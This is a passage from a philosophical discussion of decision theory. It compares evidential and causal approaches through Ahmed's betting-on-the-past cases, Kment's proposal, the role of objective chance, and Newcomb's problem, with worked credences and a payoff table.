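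This explains both of Ahmed's verdicts with one principle, and it handles the bet with the biased coin. But it also implies, surprisingly, that you should sometimes deny a proposition you think is probably true. Suppose you are 60% confident that L is true and determines that you will deny it, 10% confident that L is true and determines that you will affirm it, and 30% confident that L is false and that the laws leave your choice open, with a 1/7 chance that you will affirm L. To assess affirming L, Kment sets aside the first possibility, which leaves L with a probability of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. To assess denying L, Kment sets aside the second, which leaves a probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33%, that L is false. So you should deny L, even though you are 70% confident that it is true.

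Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But your credence that you are right is 70% given that you affirm L and only 30% given that you deny it, so an evidential theorist would affirm L. A causal theorist may be used to ignoring such conditional credences, but one reason for wanting a new theory was to stop people from betting against laws they believe in.

### Whether objective chance would help

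Ahmed thinks the problem would remain even if human choices were partly a matter of chance, though all these cases would then look different. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past, and suppose that, under indeterministic laws, you should be 20% confident of Q if you raise your hand and 80% confident if you lower it.

| | Q is true | Q is false | Expected value given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
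| Raise your hand | Win $3 | Lose $1 | −$0.20 |
| Lower your hand | Win $1 | Lose $3 | +$0.20 |

Raising your hand is still $2 better in each column, so the causal theory recommends it, although you should expect to lose money if you do.

Chance makes the recommendation easier to defend because winning $3 with a raised hand is now physically possible, and making sense of it no longer requires imagining a miracle. A causal theorist can treat this as another Newcomb problem and say that people who raise their hands do badly on average because of a past they could not affect, but that each does $2 better than if they had not raised their hand. Adding chance removes the certain loss, but the dispute between evidential and causal theorists continues.

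The chance would have to be genuine in the incompatibilist's sense. List and Pivato might say that, at the level of people and their actions, you have a chance of one half of raising your hand even in a deterministic world. That kind of chance would not help with Betting on the Past, because the payoffs depend on the exact microstate, and you know that P is true if and only if you lower your hand.

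Theories that treat determinism as a special case must also explain why a tiny amount of chance should matter so much. In Newcomb's problem, suppose your credence that the opaque box contains the million is one half. If you are sure that the past gives one of your acts a 99.99% chance but does not determine which you perform, then on Kment's theory taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. These values are the same if the chance is 99.9999%. If you become certain that the past determines your choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so you should take one box. Kment replies that this jump is reasonable because becoming certain of determinism abruptly changes what follows from the assumption that an act is possible.

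Sandgren and Williamson consider a similar question, whether someone who is only 99% sure that an outcome would violate the laws may ignore that outcome. They discuss requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge, but do not choose among them. If certainty is required, hardly anyone can use their solution, because hardly anyone is certain of determinism. Requiring only confidence above some threshold lets more people use it, but a small change in confidence can then reverse the advice.

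Both older theories avoid these jumps. An evidential theorist takes one box and lowers their hand whether the past settles the choice or only makes it very probable. An orthodox causal theorist takes both boxes and raises their hand, even when they are certain to lose the dollar.
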